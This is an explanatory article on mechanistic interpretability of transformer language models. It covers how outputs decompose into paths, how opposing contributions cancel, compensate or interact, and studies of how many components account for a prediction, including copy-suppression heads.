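# Cancellation and interference between paths in transformer circuits

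## Paths through a transformer and the three ways they interfere

A transformer is the type of neural network behind nearly all current large language models. It takes in text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words) and computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The higher a token's logit, the more probable the model makes it as the next token. Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that studies which internal parts of such a network produce a given prediction, and how.

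One basic tool of circuit analysis is writing the output as a sum over paths. A path is a route from input to output that passes through some components and skips others. Real models contain far too many paths to list, so an explanation keeps a handful and leaves out the rest. This works well when the omitted paths are small and the paths act independently. It can mislead when large paths of opposite sign offset each other, when removing a path changes how the rest of the network behaves, or when the effect of one path depends on what travels along another.

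### The residual stream

An ordinary transformer layer has several attention heads side by side, followed by one MLP (multilayer perceptron). An attention head moves information between positions in the text. For each position, it computes a weighted average of vectors from that position and the earlier ones. The table of weights is the head's attention pattern. An MLP is a block of neurons that processes each position on its own.

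These components exchange information through the residual stream, a vector at each position that runs the length of the network. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda et al., 2021) set out the view of the stream that most later work follows. The stream begins as the token's embedding, the vector that encodes the token. At any depth it equals that embedding plus the outputs of all the components so far. A component reads from the stream by multiplying it by one of its own matrices, and writes by multiplying its result by another and adding the product to the stream. After the last layer, the unembedding matrix turns the total into logits.

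Because the stream is a sum, a vector that a head writes in layer 2 is still there in layer 40 unless something offsets it. Even components many layers apart are therefore directly connected. The strength of their connection, the virtual weight, is the product of the first one's output matrix and the second one's input matrix. Because the stream is a sum, a component also can delete information only by adding its negative. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in some neurons whose input and output weights point in nearly opposite directions, which would clear from the stream what an earlier layer had put there. The architecture therefore gives reason to expect terms of opposite sign, even before we look at what a particular model has learned.

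### Multiplying out a two-layer model

Take a small model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs, and ignore normalisation for the moment. Let t stand for the input tokens, E for the embedding matrix and U for the unembedding matrix. Write H₁ for the map that takes the stream to the summed output of the first layer's heads, and H₂ for the same map in the second layer. Each layer adds its output to the stream it has read, so its full effect is I + H, where the identity matrix I stands for the part that passes by unchanged. The model is then a product:

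logits = U (I + H₂)(I + H₁) E t

Multiplying out the brackets turns the product into a sum:

logits = U E t + U H₁ E t + U H₂ E t + U H₂ H₁ E t

The first term is the direct path, which runs from the embedding to the unembedding without passing through any head. It depends only on the current token, so it can only contribute statistics about which token tends to follow which. The second and third terms cover paths through one head, in the first or the second layer. The last term covers paths through a first-layer head and then a second-layer head. Elhage and colleagues call each such pair a virtual attention head because it behaves like a single head. If the head in layer i has attention pattern Aᵢ and the matrix Wᵢ describes what it copies, the pair has the pattern A₂A₁ and the matrix W₂W₁.

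With 12 heads in each layer, this gives one direct path, 24 single-head paths and 144 virtual heads, for a total of 169. GPT-2 small, a 2019 OpenAI language model that is a standard test subject in interpretability research, has 12 layers of 12 heads, so the same expansion gives 13¹² paths, about 23 trillion, before counting any MLP. Long paths don't necessarily matter much. In the two-layer model that Elhage and colleagues analyzed, the virtual heads together had only a small marginal effect on the loss.

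The expansion uses only the distributive law, so the sum is exact as long as H₁ and H₂ are constant matrices. In a normal run they vary, because each head computes its attention pattern from the text. Elhage and colleagues deal with this by imagining two runs. The first records every attention pattern, and the second uses the recorded patterns instead of computing new ones, which makes its logits a linear function of the tokens.

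The same algebra applies to an ordinary layer when linear approximations replace its parts. *How Do Deep Networks Encode and Selectively Use Information?* (2026) expands such a layer, with A for attention and M for the MLP, as (I + M)(I + A)v = v + Av + Mv + MAv. The four terms are the bypass, the attention-only route, the MLP-only route and the route through both.

### What breaks the exact sum

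Fixing the attention patterns hides how one head affects where another attends. The induction head is an example. This second-layer head finds an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies whatever came after it, so that the model can continue a repeated sequence. It can do this only because a first-layer head has already written, at each position, which token came just before. The first-layer head affects where the induction head attends by changing the keys that the induction head matches its query against. The expansion above has no separate term for this influence, because it is part of the pattern A₂, which the second run holds fixed. The frozen sum is exact for this prompt but omits one of the main things the first-layer head does.

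MLPs are harder to handle. A neuron applies a nonlinear function to its input, so its output for a sum of inputs is generally not the sum of its outputs for each input alone. Suppose a neuron passes on only the part of its input that exceeds 1.5. Two paths that each deliver 1 produce nothing separately and 0.5 together, and there is no unique way to divide the 0.5 between them. One can still follow paths exactly up to the neuron's input and onward from its output. Because of this nonlinearity, Elhage and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot linearise through MLPs as they do through attention layers, and they call their lack of progress on MLPs a major weakness of the work.

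Most transformers apply layer normalisation each time a component reads from the stream. It subtracts the vector's mean, divides by its standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Everything except the division can be folded into the neighbouring matrices. The division multiplies every path through that point by the same number, so Elhage and colleagues treat it as a variable reweighting of the path terms, which they say makes paths through different sets of layers hard to compare. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, still presents this folding as the usual but approximate way to keep the stream additive.

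Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, tested this approximation at the final normalisation of GPT-2 small. To find each head's true direct effect, they subtracted its output from the final residual stream, recomputed the normalisation scale, and measured the change in the correct token's logit. They compared this with the customary estimate, which keeps the recorded scale. Over 1,000 sequences of 512 tokens, the two differed by 49% of the average size of the true effect (95% interval 30% to 66%). The gap fell to zero when they fine-tuned the model to run without layer normalisation. The measurement covers single heads and a single logit, so it does not carry over directly to whole paths, but an error of that order could change which of two similar heads appears to have the larger effect.

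Researchers commonly respond by holding more of the model's computation constant. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) describes one current method, which replaces the MLPs with transcoders (trained substitutes whose units are easier to interpret), adds a correction for their errors on the prompt, and fixes both the attention patterns and the normalisation divisors. Direct effects between units are then linear and exact, but they are exact for a replacement model that matches the original on one input, and they omit every effect on the attention patterns.

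### Measuring a path

Measuring a path's size requires a single output number, usually the logit difference, which is the model's score for the right token minus its score for a chosen wrong one. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses the prompt "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to" and measures the logit for "Mary" minus the logit for "John". A component that raises both logits equally does not change the difference. Apart from normalisation, the logit difference is also linear in the residual stream, so each component's output adds a definite amount to it. Probabilities are not linear in the stream. Adding 2 to a logit may raise a probability by one percentage point or by forty, depending on where it started.

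A path's contribution is the signed amount it adds to this number. The net of a set of paths is the sum of their contributions, and the gross is the sum of the absolute values of those contributions. Liu, Ganguli and colleagues (2026), in *Revealing Pathway Interactions in Network Computations with Complete Path Contribution*, measure cancellation by dividing the gross by the absolute value of the net. This ratio is 1 when all the contributions have the same sign and rises as more of the gross cancels.

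Researchers test such figures by intervening on the model. Ablation replaces a component's output, or what travels along one path, with an uninformative value such as zero or its average over a dataset. Patching replaces it with the value from a run on another prompt. Heimersheim and Nanda distinguish noising, which puts values from an altered prompt into a run on the original to show what is necessary for the behaviour, from denoising, which puts original values into a run on the altered prompt to show what is enough to restore it. Patching a whole component affects everything after it, whereas path patching lets the change reach only one chosen target.

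Such work usually produces a circuit, the subset of components, edges or paths kept in an explanation. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) gives the standard definition of a circuit as a sparse subgraph of the network responsible for a given behaviour. To check a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and compute the recovered share, which is the fraction of the full model's performance that remains. Variants of this measure differ in the values that replace the ablated parts and in whether they report a ratio or a gap.

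A small invented example shows how these quantities can come apart. A two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer has exactly four paths. Suppose that on some prompt, with the attention patterns frozen, they contribute as follows to the logit difference:

- first head only: +6
- second head only: −5
- first head, then second head: +4
- direct path: −2

The gross is 17, about 5.7 times the net of 3. We can build a circuit by adding paths in order of absolute size and setting every omitted path to zero.

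| Paths kept | Logit difference | Recovered share |
|---|---|---|
| +6 | 6 | 200% |
| +6, −5 | 1 | 33% |
| +6, −5, +4 | 5 | 167% |
| +6, −5, +4, −2 | 3 | 100% |

The share moves above and below 100% and equals it only when nothing is left out, since no smaller selection adds up to exactly 3. The first row shows an effect that Heimersheim and Nanda warn about in real models, where some heads consistently lower performance. A circuit with half the positive components and none of the negative ones can seem to recover all of the behaviour, or more. They call this an unsolved problem.

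The example also contains a conflict inside a single component. Two paths through the second head contribute −5 and +4 to the logit difference. Zeroing that head raises the logit difference only from 3 to 4, so by this test the head hardly matters, even though the absolute values of the two contributions sum to 9.

### Cancellation, compensation and interaction

Cancellation is the simplest way for paths to interfere. The paths make fixed contributions with opposite signs, such as +6 and −5, so their total, +1, is much smaller than either contribution. Deleting the −5 path in the frozen model raises the logit difference by 5, from 3 to 8.

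Compensation, also called self-repair, appears only when a path is removed. If an experimenter deletes the +6 path, later components change their output to make up part of the loss. Heimersheim and Nanda cite a finding that such backup replaces about 70% of what a removed component supplied. If that held here, the later components would add 4.2, and the logit difference would drop from 3 to 1.2, instead of to the −3 expected from summing the remaining paths. The experimenter would then measure the path's contribution as 1.8 instead of 6.

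Edin, Christensen and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation*, show how this can happen within one attention head. A head that gives weights of 0.5, 0.5 and 0 to three positions holding the values 1, 1 and 0 has an output of 1. If the first position's score is suppressed, the softmax, which makes the weights sum to one, moves the lost weight to the second position. That position holds the same value, so the output is still 1. The output changes only when both scores are suppressed. Layer normalisation has a similar effect, because removing a component shrinks the stream, and dividing by a smaller number enlarges everything that remains.

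In an interaction, the effect of one path depends on the value that another carries. Liu and colleagues use a toy network that computes d = a + b − ab, where the last term comes from a unit c that both inputs feed. The path from a through c changes the output by −1 when a and b are both 1, but has no effect when b is 0. They compare two tests with both inputs at 1, where the output is 1. Removing one path at a time gives an effect of 1 for each of the two direct paths and −1 for each of the two paths through c, which sum to 0. Keeping only one path at a time gives 1 for each direct path and 0 for each path through c, which sum to 2. Neither sum equals the output, because the first test counts the product twice and the second leaves it out.

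*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidvanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) gives a general way to measure the interaction between a component and the routes around it. It uses four runs: one on the original prompt, one on an altered prompt, and two mixed runs in which the component has its value from one prompt while everything around it has its value from the other. The interaction is the sum of the first two outputs minus the sum of the two mixed outputs. It is zero if the component and its surroundings act separately. In the toy network, with a as the component and b as the surroundings, it is 1 + 0 − 1 − 1 = −1, which is the product term.

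Edin and colleagues class self-repair as a kind of interaction, which is right in the broad sense because removing two redundant parts together has a larger effect than the separate removals would predict. The term "self-repair" is still useful because it refers specifically to a later part changing in a way that offsets what the experimenter removed. Interactions in general can also amplify an effect or reverse its sign.

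Cancellation can occur in a fully linear model, but compensation and interaction between paths need a nonlinearity. Vaidvanathan and colleagues prove that their interaction term vanishes whenever the computation after the component is affine (linear plus a constant). Liu and colleagues note that on linear networks path patching gives the same result as their own measure. In the frozen four-path model, deleting one path does not change the values of the other three.

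Even there, deleting a whole head can remove more than one path. Zeroing the first head also changes the second head's output, because the second head reads from the first. The +6 and the +4 both disappear, and the logit difference falls from 3 to −7. If the path through both heads had contributed −4 instead of +4, the change in the second head's output would have offset part of the loss, and someone looking only at the heads would have reported compensation. The sum over paths would already have included that −4 as an ordinary cancelling term before the deletion.

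## The view that a few paths are enough

The argument for accepting an explanation that keeps only a few dozen parts is that everything it omits is either small or adds up to almost nothing, so the few large terms explain the model's answer. Elhage and colleagues tested this idea early on in a two-layer model. The most ambitious recent version is *Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026), a September preprint that counts the parts behind single predictions in eighteen models.

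### Testing paths by length

Elhage and colleagues asked whether they could ignore the virtual attention heads in their two-layer model. When they compared the weight matrices of the two layers, they saw little sign that second-layer heads passed on what first-layer heads had copied. Still, many pairs of heads that are negligible individually could matter together. They could not just switch off the virtual heads, because the network does not store them as separate parts, and they appear only when its equations are multiplied out. Running the multiplied-out version would be very slow, and the running time would grow exponentially with the number of layers.

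Their solution, term importance analysis, sorts paths by order, meaning the number of heads a path passes through. It runs the model several times on the same text:

1. Run the model normally and save every attention pattern.
2. Run it again with the saved patterns. Save each head's output, but add zeros to the residual stream in its place. Only the direct path now reaches the output. Record the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts the text.
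3. Run it again with the same patterns. Save each head's new output, and add the output saved in step 2 to the stream in its place. The direct path and all the single-head paths now reach the output. Record the loss.
4. Repeat step 3, each time adding the outputs saved in the run before. Every repetition lets in the paths that pass through one more head.

The drop in loss from one run to the next is the marginal effect of one order. In the third run, the second-layer head reads a stream that already contains the first-layer head's output, so its own output includes the path through both heads. The experimenter saves that output for the fourth run and instead adds the one saved in the second run, which the head computed from the embedding alone. The two-head path therefore first affects the loss in the fourth run. A two-layer model needs four runs, and an attention-only model with twelve layers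 would need fourteen.

In the real two-layer model, the second-order terms had only the small effect already mentioned. Elhage and colleagues concluded that efforts to understand such a model should focus on the direct path and the individual heads, particularly those in the second layer.

*A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* found that virtual heads matter little in its model, but says they may well matter more in others, especially larger ones. The number of two-head combinations grows with the square of the number of layers. The test also covers only what heads copy. It holds attention patterns fixed, so it misses the effect of earlier heads on those patterns, which induction heads depend on. A later correction reports that a bug had hidden some of the connections between heads in one diagram, and that two of the induction heads also rely on an additional head. The bug did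 not affect the loss measurements, but that diagram was the original reason for expecting virtual heads to be negligible.

The individual terms in an order can be large even when the order's marginal effect is small. In the invented four-path model from the previous section, the successive runs would give logit differences of −2, −1 and 3. The two single-head paths together add only 1, although their contributions are +6 and −5. Effects can also cancel across tokens, because the loss is an average, and a set of paths that helps on some tokens and hurts on others may leave it almost unchanged. The analysis therefore supports leaving out all the second-order terms together, but not keeping one interesting virtual head and dropping the others, since the others may include whatever offsets it.

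### Counting components against the net

Oskin works with components instead of paths. A component is either one MLP neuron or one of the 64 channels that make up an attention head's output. His main model has the same architecture as GPT-2 small, trained from scratch, which gives 46,080 components. Each one writes a fixed vector to the residual stream, multiplied by a number that depends on the input. Its contribution to the logit of token t is

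κᵤ = aᵤ ⟨cᵤ, γ ⊙ (Uₜ − Ū)/ρ⟩

Here aᵤ is the component's activation and cᵤ is the vector it writes. Uₜ is the unembedding vector for token t and Ū is the average unembedding vector over the vocabulary, so the formula measures how much the component raises the logit of t relative to the average logit. γ and ρ are the learned scale and the divisor of the final normalisation. The contributions add up exactly to a net, N, provided ρ is held at its recorded value. N excludes the embeddings' direct contribution to the logit.

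In terms of paths, a component's contribution is the sum of all paths that pass through it last. Oskin measures the further cancellation between components, after any cancellation among the paths within each component's sum.

That further cancellation is large. The negative contributions to a prediction, which Oskin calls the opposing mass, have a total size about seven times the net in the median of his eighteen models and twenty times the net in his main model. His abstract describes the opposing mass as seven times the mass "carrying" the prediction, which is easy to misread as a comparison with the supporting contributions. The comparison can only be with the net, because if the net is positive, the supporting contributions must add up to more than the opposing ones.

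Oskin then asks how many components are needed to account for 90% of a prediction, and the answer depends on what the 90% is a share of. He used 115 predictions, each the model's first choice with a probability of at least 0.3. The table gives his medians next to the results of applying the same three rules to the invented four-path example.

| 90% of what | Four-path example | Oskin's main model |
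|---|---|---|
| Net | 1 of 4 | 53 of 46,080 |
| Positive contributions only | 2 of 4 | 11,974 of 46,080 |
| Sum of absolute sizes (gross) | 4 of 4 | 23,971 of 46,080 |

The attribution and the predictions are the same in all three rows. Oskin argues that the gross count, which he calls standard, is misleading because it treats everything that pushes against the answer as part of the answer. He found the same gap in twelve models trained by others, with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. Their net counts ran from 31 to 330, and their gross counts were 106 to 1,102 times larger.

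### How much of the small count is arithmetic

Part of the gap comes from the choice of total. Let the net be 1. If the opposing mass is 7, the supporting mass must be 8, and reaching 90% of the net takes 0.9 out of 8, or about 11% of the supporting mass. The same calculation applies to Oskin's definition, because he sorts the components from most positive to most negative and adds from the top until the running total passes 90% of the net, which happens while he is still adding positive terms. In his main model, the opposing mass is 20, so the target is 0.9 out of 21, or about 4% of the supporting mass. The 53 components supply that 0.9, and the components he leaves out supply 20.1 in support and 20 in opposition, for a net of 0.1.

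Any model with this much cancellation will therefore have a fairly small net count. If half of the 46,080 components were positive and all of these contributed equally, about 1,000 of them would reach the target. The fall from 11,974 to 1,000 comes mostly from setting a lower target, while the fall from 1,000 to 53 occurs because the model's largest positive contributions are far bigger than the typical one.

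The same arithmetic weakens one of Oskin's robustness checks. He reports that the count barely depends on the 90% figure, because it is about a fifth to a quarter smaller at 80% and about a fifth larger at 99%. But the supporting mass is 21 times the net, so 80% and 99% of the net are only 3.8% and 4.7% of the supporting mass. It would be surprising if the count changed a lot over such a narrow range.

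Small counts can also come from models that work badly. Oskin trained eight copies of his main model from different random starts, and three failed to reach normal quality. In the worst of these, a single component reached 90% of the net. The count was also small in one of the five good copies, where four attention channels write large constant values at every position and dominate the sum. The net count there was one or two components, and rose to 94 once Oskin subtracted the constants. He also cites Chen and colleagues, who found that repeatedly dividing by a signed total through many layers reduced their ranking to chance.

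Oskin replies that his count of 53 uses only one such sum, at the output. The warning applies more to what he does next, which is to trace each component back to those that supply its input, repeating until no new ones appear. He uses signed totals at every step of this tracing, where cancellation is much greater than at the output. About a dozen sources supply 90% of a component's net input, while it takes many thousands to supply 90% of the gross input. The finished graph contains between 1.1% and 3.4% of the components in the twelve outside models. For Mistral 7B, that is about 11,000 components, compared with about 350 at the last step. So even by his count, only the components that write the answer directly are few, and a complete route from input to output involves many more.

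The choice of unit also changes the numbers. Counting whole attention heads instead of channels reduces the figure from 53 to 24 and raises attention's share of the set from 27% to 45%.

### Removing the largest components

The accounting partly builds in a small number, so the case for small explanations depends on Oskin's interventions on the model. He first tested which components a prediction needs by zeroing the top k components at the position where the model makes its prediction, rerunning the model, and checking whether its first choice changed. As a control, he zeroed the same number of randomly chosen components. Zeroing the top 128 changed nearly every prediction, while zeroing random components changed at most 5% at any k he tested.

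To find the smallest number needed to change the model's first choice, he removed components in order of contribution, one more each time. The median was 13, counting only the predictions that changed by the time he had removed the whole set that carries 90% of the net. In a separate check on 39 predictions from the main model, 14 never changed, whichever prefix of that set he removed. For those predictions, the model can give the answer without the components that "carry" it.

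Random removal is also a fairly weak control, because most of the 46,080 components contribute very little and a random handful will usually miss all the important ones. Comparing the signed ranking with other rankings is a harder test. For each ranking, Oskin divided the fall in the predicted token's logit by the average change in all the other logits, so a high score means that the removal affected the predicted token much more than the others. With 16 components removed, his signed ranking scored 5.1, compared with 2.9 for a ranking by absolute contribution and 3.0 for a ranking by activation size. This is good evidence that the signed ranking finds components that matter for this particular token. However, the absolute ranking is at a disadvantage because it includes large negative contributors, whose removal can raise the logit.

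The removals also lowered the logit by less than the sum predicts. It fell by only 42% to 50% of the total contribution removed, because the remaining components compensated for the rest. In the main model, 28% of the predictions that changed did so inconsistently, meaning that removing a longer list of components could restore an answer that was lost when a shorter list was removed. A later section discusses what a removal measures when the rest of the network compensates.

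### Keeping only a few components

The second test runs in the opposite direction. Oskin kept a small set of components at the prediction position, set every other component there to zero, and let the survivors recompute from what was left. A set counts as sufficient if the model still gives the same first choice. (How much the choice of zero matters is a question for a later section. Oskin got similar sizes, 18 components against 16, when he filled the gaps with the output of a fitted linear map.)

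He found these sets with a search that starts from the components that the removal test identified. If the model no longer gives the right token, the search finds the kept component whose contribution has fallen furthest below normal and adds the components that feed it. It repeats this until the token returns, then drops every member it can without losing the token again.

Oskin set aside the 12% of 150 predictions where the embedding alone gave the right token. The search succeeded on 115 of the rest, and the median result was 8 components out of 46,080. Eight components chosen at random did not reproduce the token on any of these 115.

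In the other, more informative control, the eight components with the largest contributions reproduced the token on only 7% of the predictions. So the ranking that gives the figure of 53 usually does not pick out a set that can produce the answer. The search finds such a set by checking the known answer at every step. Oskin also says that the test shows such a set exists but does not give a way to predict one in advance.

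The search also doesn't find a unique set. When Oskin started it from random components instead, it succeeded on 85% of predictions, compared with 89% before, and the sets had the same median size. Where both searches succeeded, the two sets shared on average less than a third of their combined members, and in a fifth of cases they shared none. Oskin takes this to mean that the prediction is overdetermined, so that more than one set can produce it alone. This is plausible and helps explain why a prediction can survive the loss of its largest contributors. But if two sets with no members in common both pass the test, passing can't show that the model relies on either one to reach its answer in a normal run.

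Two other features of the test may make the number look smaller. The model only has to keep the same first choice, by any margin, so a set can pass while reproducing very little of the original confidence. The zeroing also applies to only one position. Every earlier position computes normally, so each attention channel in the set can read the results of the whole network's computation on the preceding text. Oskin accepts this limit and claims that eight components must be active at this position, not that eight are enough for the whole computation. A single kept channel may therefore include a very large number of paths through earlier positions.

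He ran the tests on outside models too, and a selection of the results is below. The first three figures are medians.

| Model | Reach 90% of net | Removal changes the answer | Smallest sufficient set found | Search succeeded on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oskin's main model | 53 | 13 | 8 | 115 of 150 |
| GPT-2 small | 81 | 12 | 6 | 131 of 150 |
| OPT 125M | 31 | 6 | 16 | 141 of 150 |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 101 | 7 | 6 | 60 of 150 |
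| Qwen2.5 7B | 191 | 9 | 2 | 32 of 60 |
| Mistral 7B | 330 | 34 | 2 | 47 of 60 |

The sufficient sets are very small in every model, and their size does not grow in step with model size, which favours the view that a few parts are enough. However, the models with the smallest sets also had many failed searches. In Qwen2.5 7B the search succeeded on only about half of the predictions. The median set size of two covers only those successes, and the other predictions may well need larger sets. On the main model, failed searches had typically gathered hundreds of components without producing the token.

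Oskin made all these measurements himself, including those on other people's models, so they are not independent confirmation. The closest outside support he cites is from Arora and colleagues, who reported that about 100 MLP neurons were enough to control a model's behaviour on a subject–verb agreement benchmark. That is a different kind of test, but the number is of the same order of magnitude as his net counts.

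### What the opposing mass is doing

None of this explains why so many components push against the answer. Oskin thinks most of the opposing contribution comes from components moving information between layers and keeping the residual stream organised so that many concepts can share it, rather than from a rival circuit. In his view, this work has side effects on the logits that mostly cancel. If he is right, an explanation can leave these terms out without losing anything about why the model chose this token. He supports this view by testing alternatives.

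The extra components might instead store information for later tokens. To test this, Oskin kept only the roughly 57 components that carry the prediction, removed everything else at that position, and compared the damage with that from keeping a random set of the same size. The predicted token's lead over its strongest competitor fell by 10.8 logits with the real set and by 36.2 with the random one. On the next 512 tokens the two sets did equally well, and he concludes that the rest of the model is not mainly storing information for later. The comparison doesn't quite show that, because both versions remove nearly all of the same 46,000 components and would do equally well whether or not those components mattered later. The better evidence is that the damage to later tokens was small in absolute terms, with loss rising by only 0.09 over the next sixteen.

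Another alternative is that the opposing mass actively suppresses wrong answers. Oskin tested this with pairs of positions that share their last four tokens but lead to different confident predictions. He checked whether the model pushed down the token that won at one position harder at the other, where it lost. In the main model, the negative contributions to the losing token were 0.96 times the positive ones, compared with 0.97 for another plausible candidate and 1.02 for a random word. Removing the eight components that pushed hardest against the losing token raised its logit by only 0.3. He found no sign of a dedicated "not this word" circuit, and the losing token mostly lost because the components supporting the winner were more active. This is the strongest part of his argument, since it compares the opposing mass with what an arbitrary token receives.

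Oskin also offers direct evidence of upkeep. For each layer, he fitted a fixed linear map that predicts what the layer will add to the stream from what the stream already holds. The map accounted for 74% of the layer's output in the main model, and when it replaced a single layer, the model's first choice stayed the same on 92% of predictions. The 74% is a square root, however, and the share of variance explained, as statisticians usually report it, is about 55%. The link to cancellation is also an inference, because Oskin shows that much of each layer's output is predictable but not that the predictable part is the opposing mass. The predictable part also contributes to the answer, since the maps alone, with no components added, gave the right token on a quarter of predictions.

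*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) uses a different kind of accounting, finds much less opposition, and assigns that opposition a function. It studies a task in which the model picks a label by following examples in its prompt. It too splits the answer's logit difference into an exact sum, but over groups of components, and it tracks how the sum changes when the experimenters flip the correct class. The total fell by 1.33. One band of late layers accounted for 1.12 of this drop and the heads that read the labels for another 0.36, while the late MLPs raised the total by 0.25.

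On this measure the opposition is about a fifth of the net, rather than seven times it. Grouping hides any cancellation inside a group, and comparing two prompts removes whatever is the same in both. Oskin found that about three quarters of the mass in his main model is a constant amount per component, whatever the text, so much of his opposing mass would probably drop out of such a comparison. In the in-context learning task, the late MLPs still push against the flip, but this doesn't look like upkeep. They act as a prior in favour of the label that has appeared most often, and the flip goes against that prior.

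## The view that opposing paths are part of the computation

Other researchers think some negative contributions respond to the input in specific and useful ways, so an explanation that leaves them out misdescribes how the model reaches its answer and how confident it is. Part of the evidence comes from single attention heads in language models that lower the logits of likely answers. The rest comes from Liu and colleagues, who developed a method that assigns a value to every path through a network and applied it to image classifiers and a model of the retina.

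### Heads that write against the right answer

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) worked out how GPT-2 small handles prompts like the first section's example about John, Mary and the bottle of milk. The right answer there is "Mary", the name that appears only once. The logit difference between the right name and the repeated one averaged 3.56 across 100,000 such sentences. To find the heads responsible, they replaced what each head sends directly to the output with its value from a sentence containing three unrelated names, and measured how the logit difference changed.

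Patching three heads in layers 9 and 10 lowered the difference sharply. Wang and colleagues call these heads name movers, because they attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. Patching two other heads, 10.7 (layer 10, head 7, counting from zero) and 11.10, raised the difference, so both heads normally lower it. These negative name movers also attend to names, but they lower the logits of the names they attend to. This behavior is built into their weights. When the researchers passed names through the heads' output matrices with the sign reversed, the same name was among the top five tokens 98% of the time, compared with 12% for an average head.

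The researchers speculated that the negative heads help the model hedge, since a less confident model has a lower loss when it is wrong. Someone might still leave these heads out, because a simpler circuit without them came closer to the whole model's logit difference. It missed by 0.1, while the full circuit of 26 heads, which includes the negative name movers, missed by 0.46. But the simpler circuit did worse on another test, in which the researchers removed the same heads from the circuit and from the model and checked whether the two still behaved alike. The simpler circuit also lacks the backup heads, which take over when the name movers are gone, so neither result isolates the effect of the negative heads.

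### Copy suppression

Head 10.7 lowers the logit of the right answer in the name task. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023) argue in *Copy Suppression* that this task gives a misleading picture of what the head does, which is clearer on ordinary text. Earlier layers often predict that a word already in the text will come up again, and the head attends back to that word and lowers its logit. In the paper's opening example, earlier layers predict "love" after "All's fair in love and", and suppressing "love" makes "war" more likely.

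On the name task, the right answer is also a word copied from earlier in the sentence, so the head lowers its logit too. Across ordinary web text, the head reduces the model's loss. Someone who looked only at the name task would see a large negative term, but couldn't tell from its sign or size whether it was upkeep, a mistake, or a generally useful behavior that hurts on this task.

McDougall and colleagues support this account with three kinds of evidence:

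- **Examples.** They sampled from the 5% of predictions that the head affects most, which account for half of its reduction in loss. In 80% of the sample, the model was already predicting a word from the text, the head attended to that word, and the word was among the ten it suppressed most.
- **Weights.** For about 85% of the tokens in the vocabulary, attending to a token makes that same token one of the ten that the head suppresses most. For about 96%, the token that the model is predicting is the one the head matches most strongly.
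- **Ablation.** They removed everything the head does except copy suppression, and measured how much of its effect remained.

In the ablation, they kept the head's output only from the 5% of earlier tokens that the model was predicting most strongly, and kept only the part of that output that lowers each token's own logit. They measured how much this changed the model's predictions using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The change was 23.1% as large as when they replaced the head's whole direct effect on the output with its average. They therefore say that copy suppression explains 76.9% of the head's effect, the figure that most later work quotes.

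That is a high share for a one-sentence description of a head across all kinds of text, but it covers only one head's direct effect. It doesn't measure how much of the cancellation in GPT-2 small comes from copy suppression, and the researchers say they cannot predict exactly when the head will act or how strongly.

The researchers also don't know why such heads form. One theory is that the heads counter overconfidence. Removing the direct effect of head 10.7 moved the model from somewhat overconfident to somewhat underconfident, which fits that theory, but the researchers note that this could be a side effect. Another theory is that early layers learn to copy words too readily and the negative heads develop to correct them. The researchers suggested testing this by looking at models partway through training.

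### What later work adds

Dahiya and Blondin (2026), in *Copying Before Suppression*, studied the same name task in public snapshots from throughout the training of Pythia, a family of open language models. Early on, the models preferred the repeated name, which is wrong. The smallest model they analysed in detail (160 million parameters) chose the right name only 32% of the time at its worst point, even while its general loss was falling. A group of heads was already copying the repeated name to the output, but the head that would later suppress that name directed less than 1% of its attention to it.

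They then put that head's parameters from the end of training into the early model. In the three model sizes they tested, this change alone recovered 35% to 68% of the improvement in logit difference by the end of training. The order of events fits the theory that suppression develops to correct copying, and the transplant is good evidence that a head can improve a model mainly by lowering a logit. But the Pythia head lowers the logit of the wrong name, so its contribution to the logit difference is positive, whereas the negative name movers in GPT-2 small lower the logit of the right name. A head can therefore suppress a token without opposing the answer, and the sign of its contribution shows only whether it opposes the answer.

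The purpose of suppression seems to differ between models. *Structure Development in List-Sorting Transformers* (2025) found copy-suppressing heads in small models trained to sort lists. These heads run in parallel with the copying heads and cannot read their output, so their suppression can't be a correction made in response to it. They also make the model slightly more confident, whereas head 10.7 makes GPT-2 small less confident.

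In a much larger model, Google's Gemma 3-12B, *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) examined heads that help change the answer when a question is negated. One head suppresses the original answer, such as "Red". Undoing the part of this head's change that came from the answer tokens raised the probability of the original answer by about 14% and lowered that of the new answer by about 3%. In the example, the head promoted words related to black, although the model's new answer was "Blue". So a head that suppresses the old answer need not supply the new one, and an explanation that includes only the parts that promote "Blue" would omit this head.

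*Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models* (2024) describes neurons that affect the model's confidence through the final layer normalisation. They change its divisor, and so the spread of the whole output distribution. The exact sums in the previous sections hold that divisor fixed, so they don't include this effect. The mechanism may be more complicated, since raising one such neuron's activation sometimes had the opposite effect. *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models* (2024) tested neurons of this type on repeated text, where GPT-2 small can predict the next word by copying. Ablating one of them reduced the entropy of the predictions, a measure of uncertainty, by up to 70%. This implies that the neuron makes the model less certain in a normal run.

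Automatic methods for finding circuits also need a rule for handling negative parts. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) points out that choosing the edges with the highest signed scores gives a circuit that performs better but leaves out important parts that lower performance. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports on a competition with two scores. One rewards circuits that include parts that help on the task, and the other rewards circuits whose preference for the right answer is as strong as the full model's. Arad and colleagues suggest that the second is better suited to explaining the whole algorithm. For example, head 10.7 is needed to explain why the gap between "Mary" and "John" is 3.56, though it may be possible to omit it when explaining only why the model ranks "Mary" higher.

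These findings are consistent with Oskin's view that most opposing mass is upkeep. Copy suppression applies to words that are already in the text and that earlier layers are predicting, and his pairs of positions did not target such cases. A few heads can do important work by suppression while making up only a small part of the opposing mass, and none of these studies measures how large that part is.

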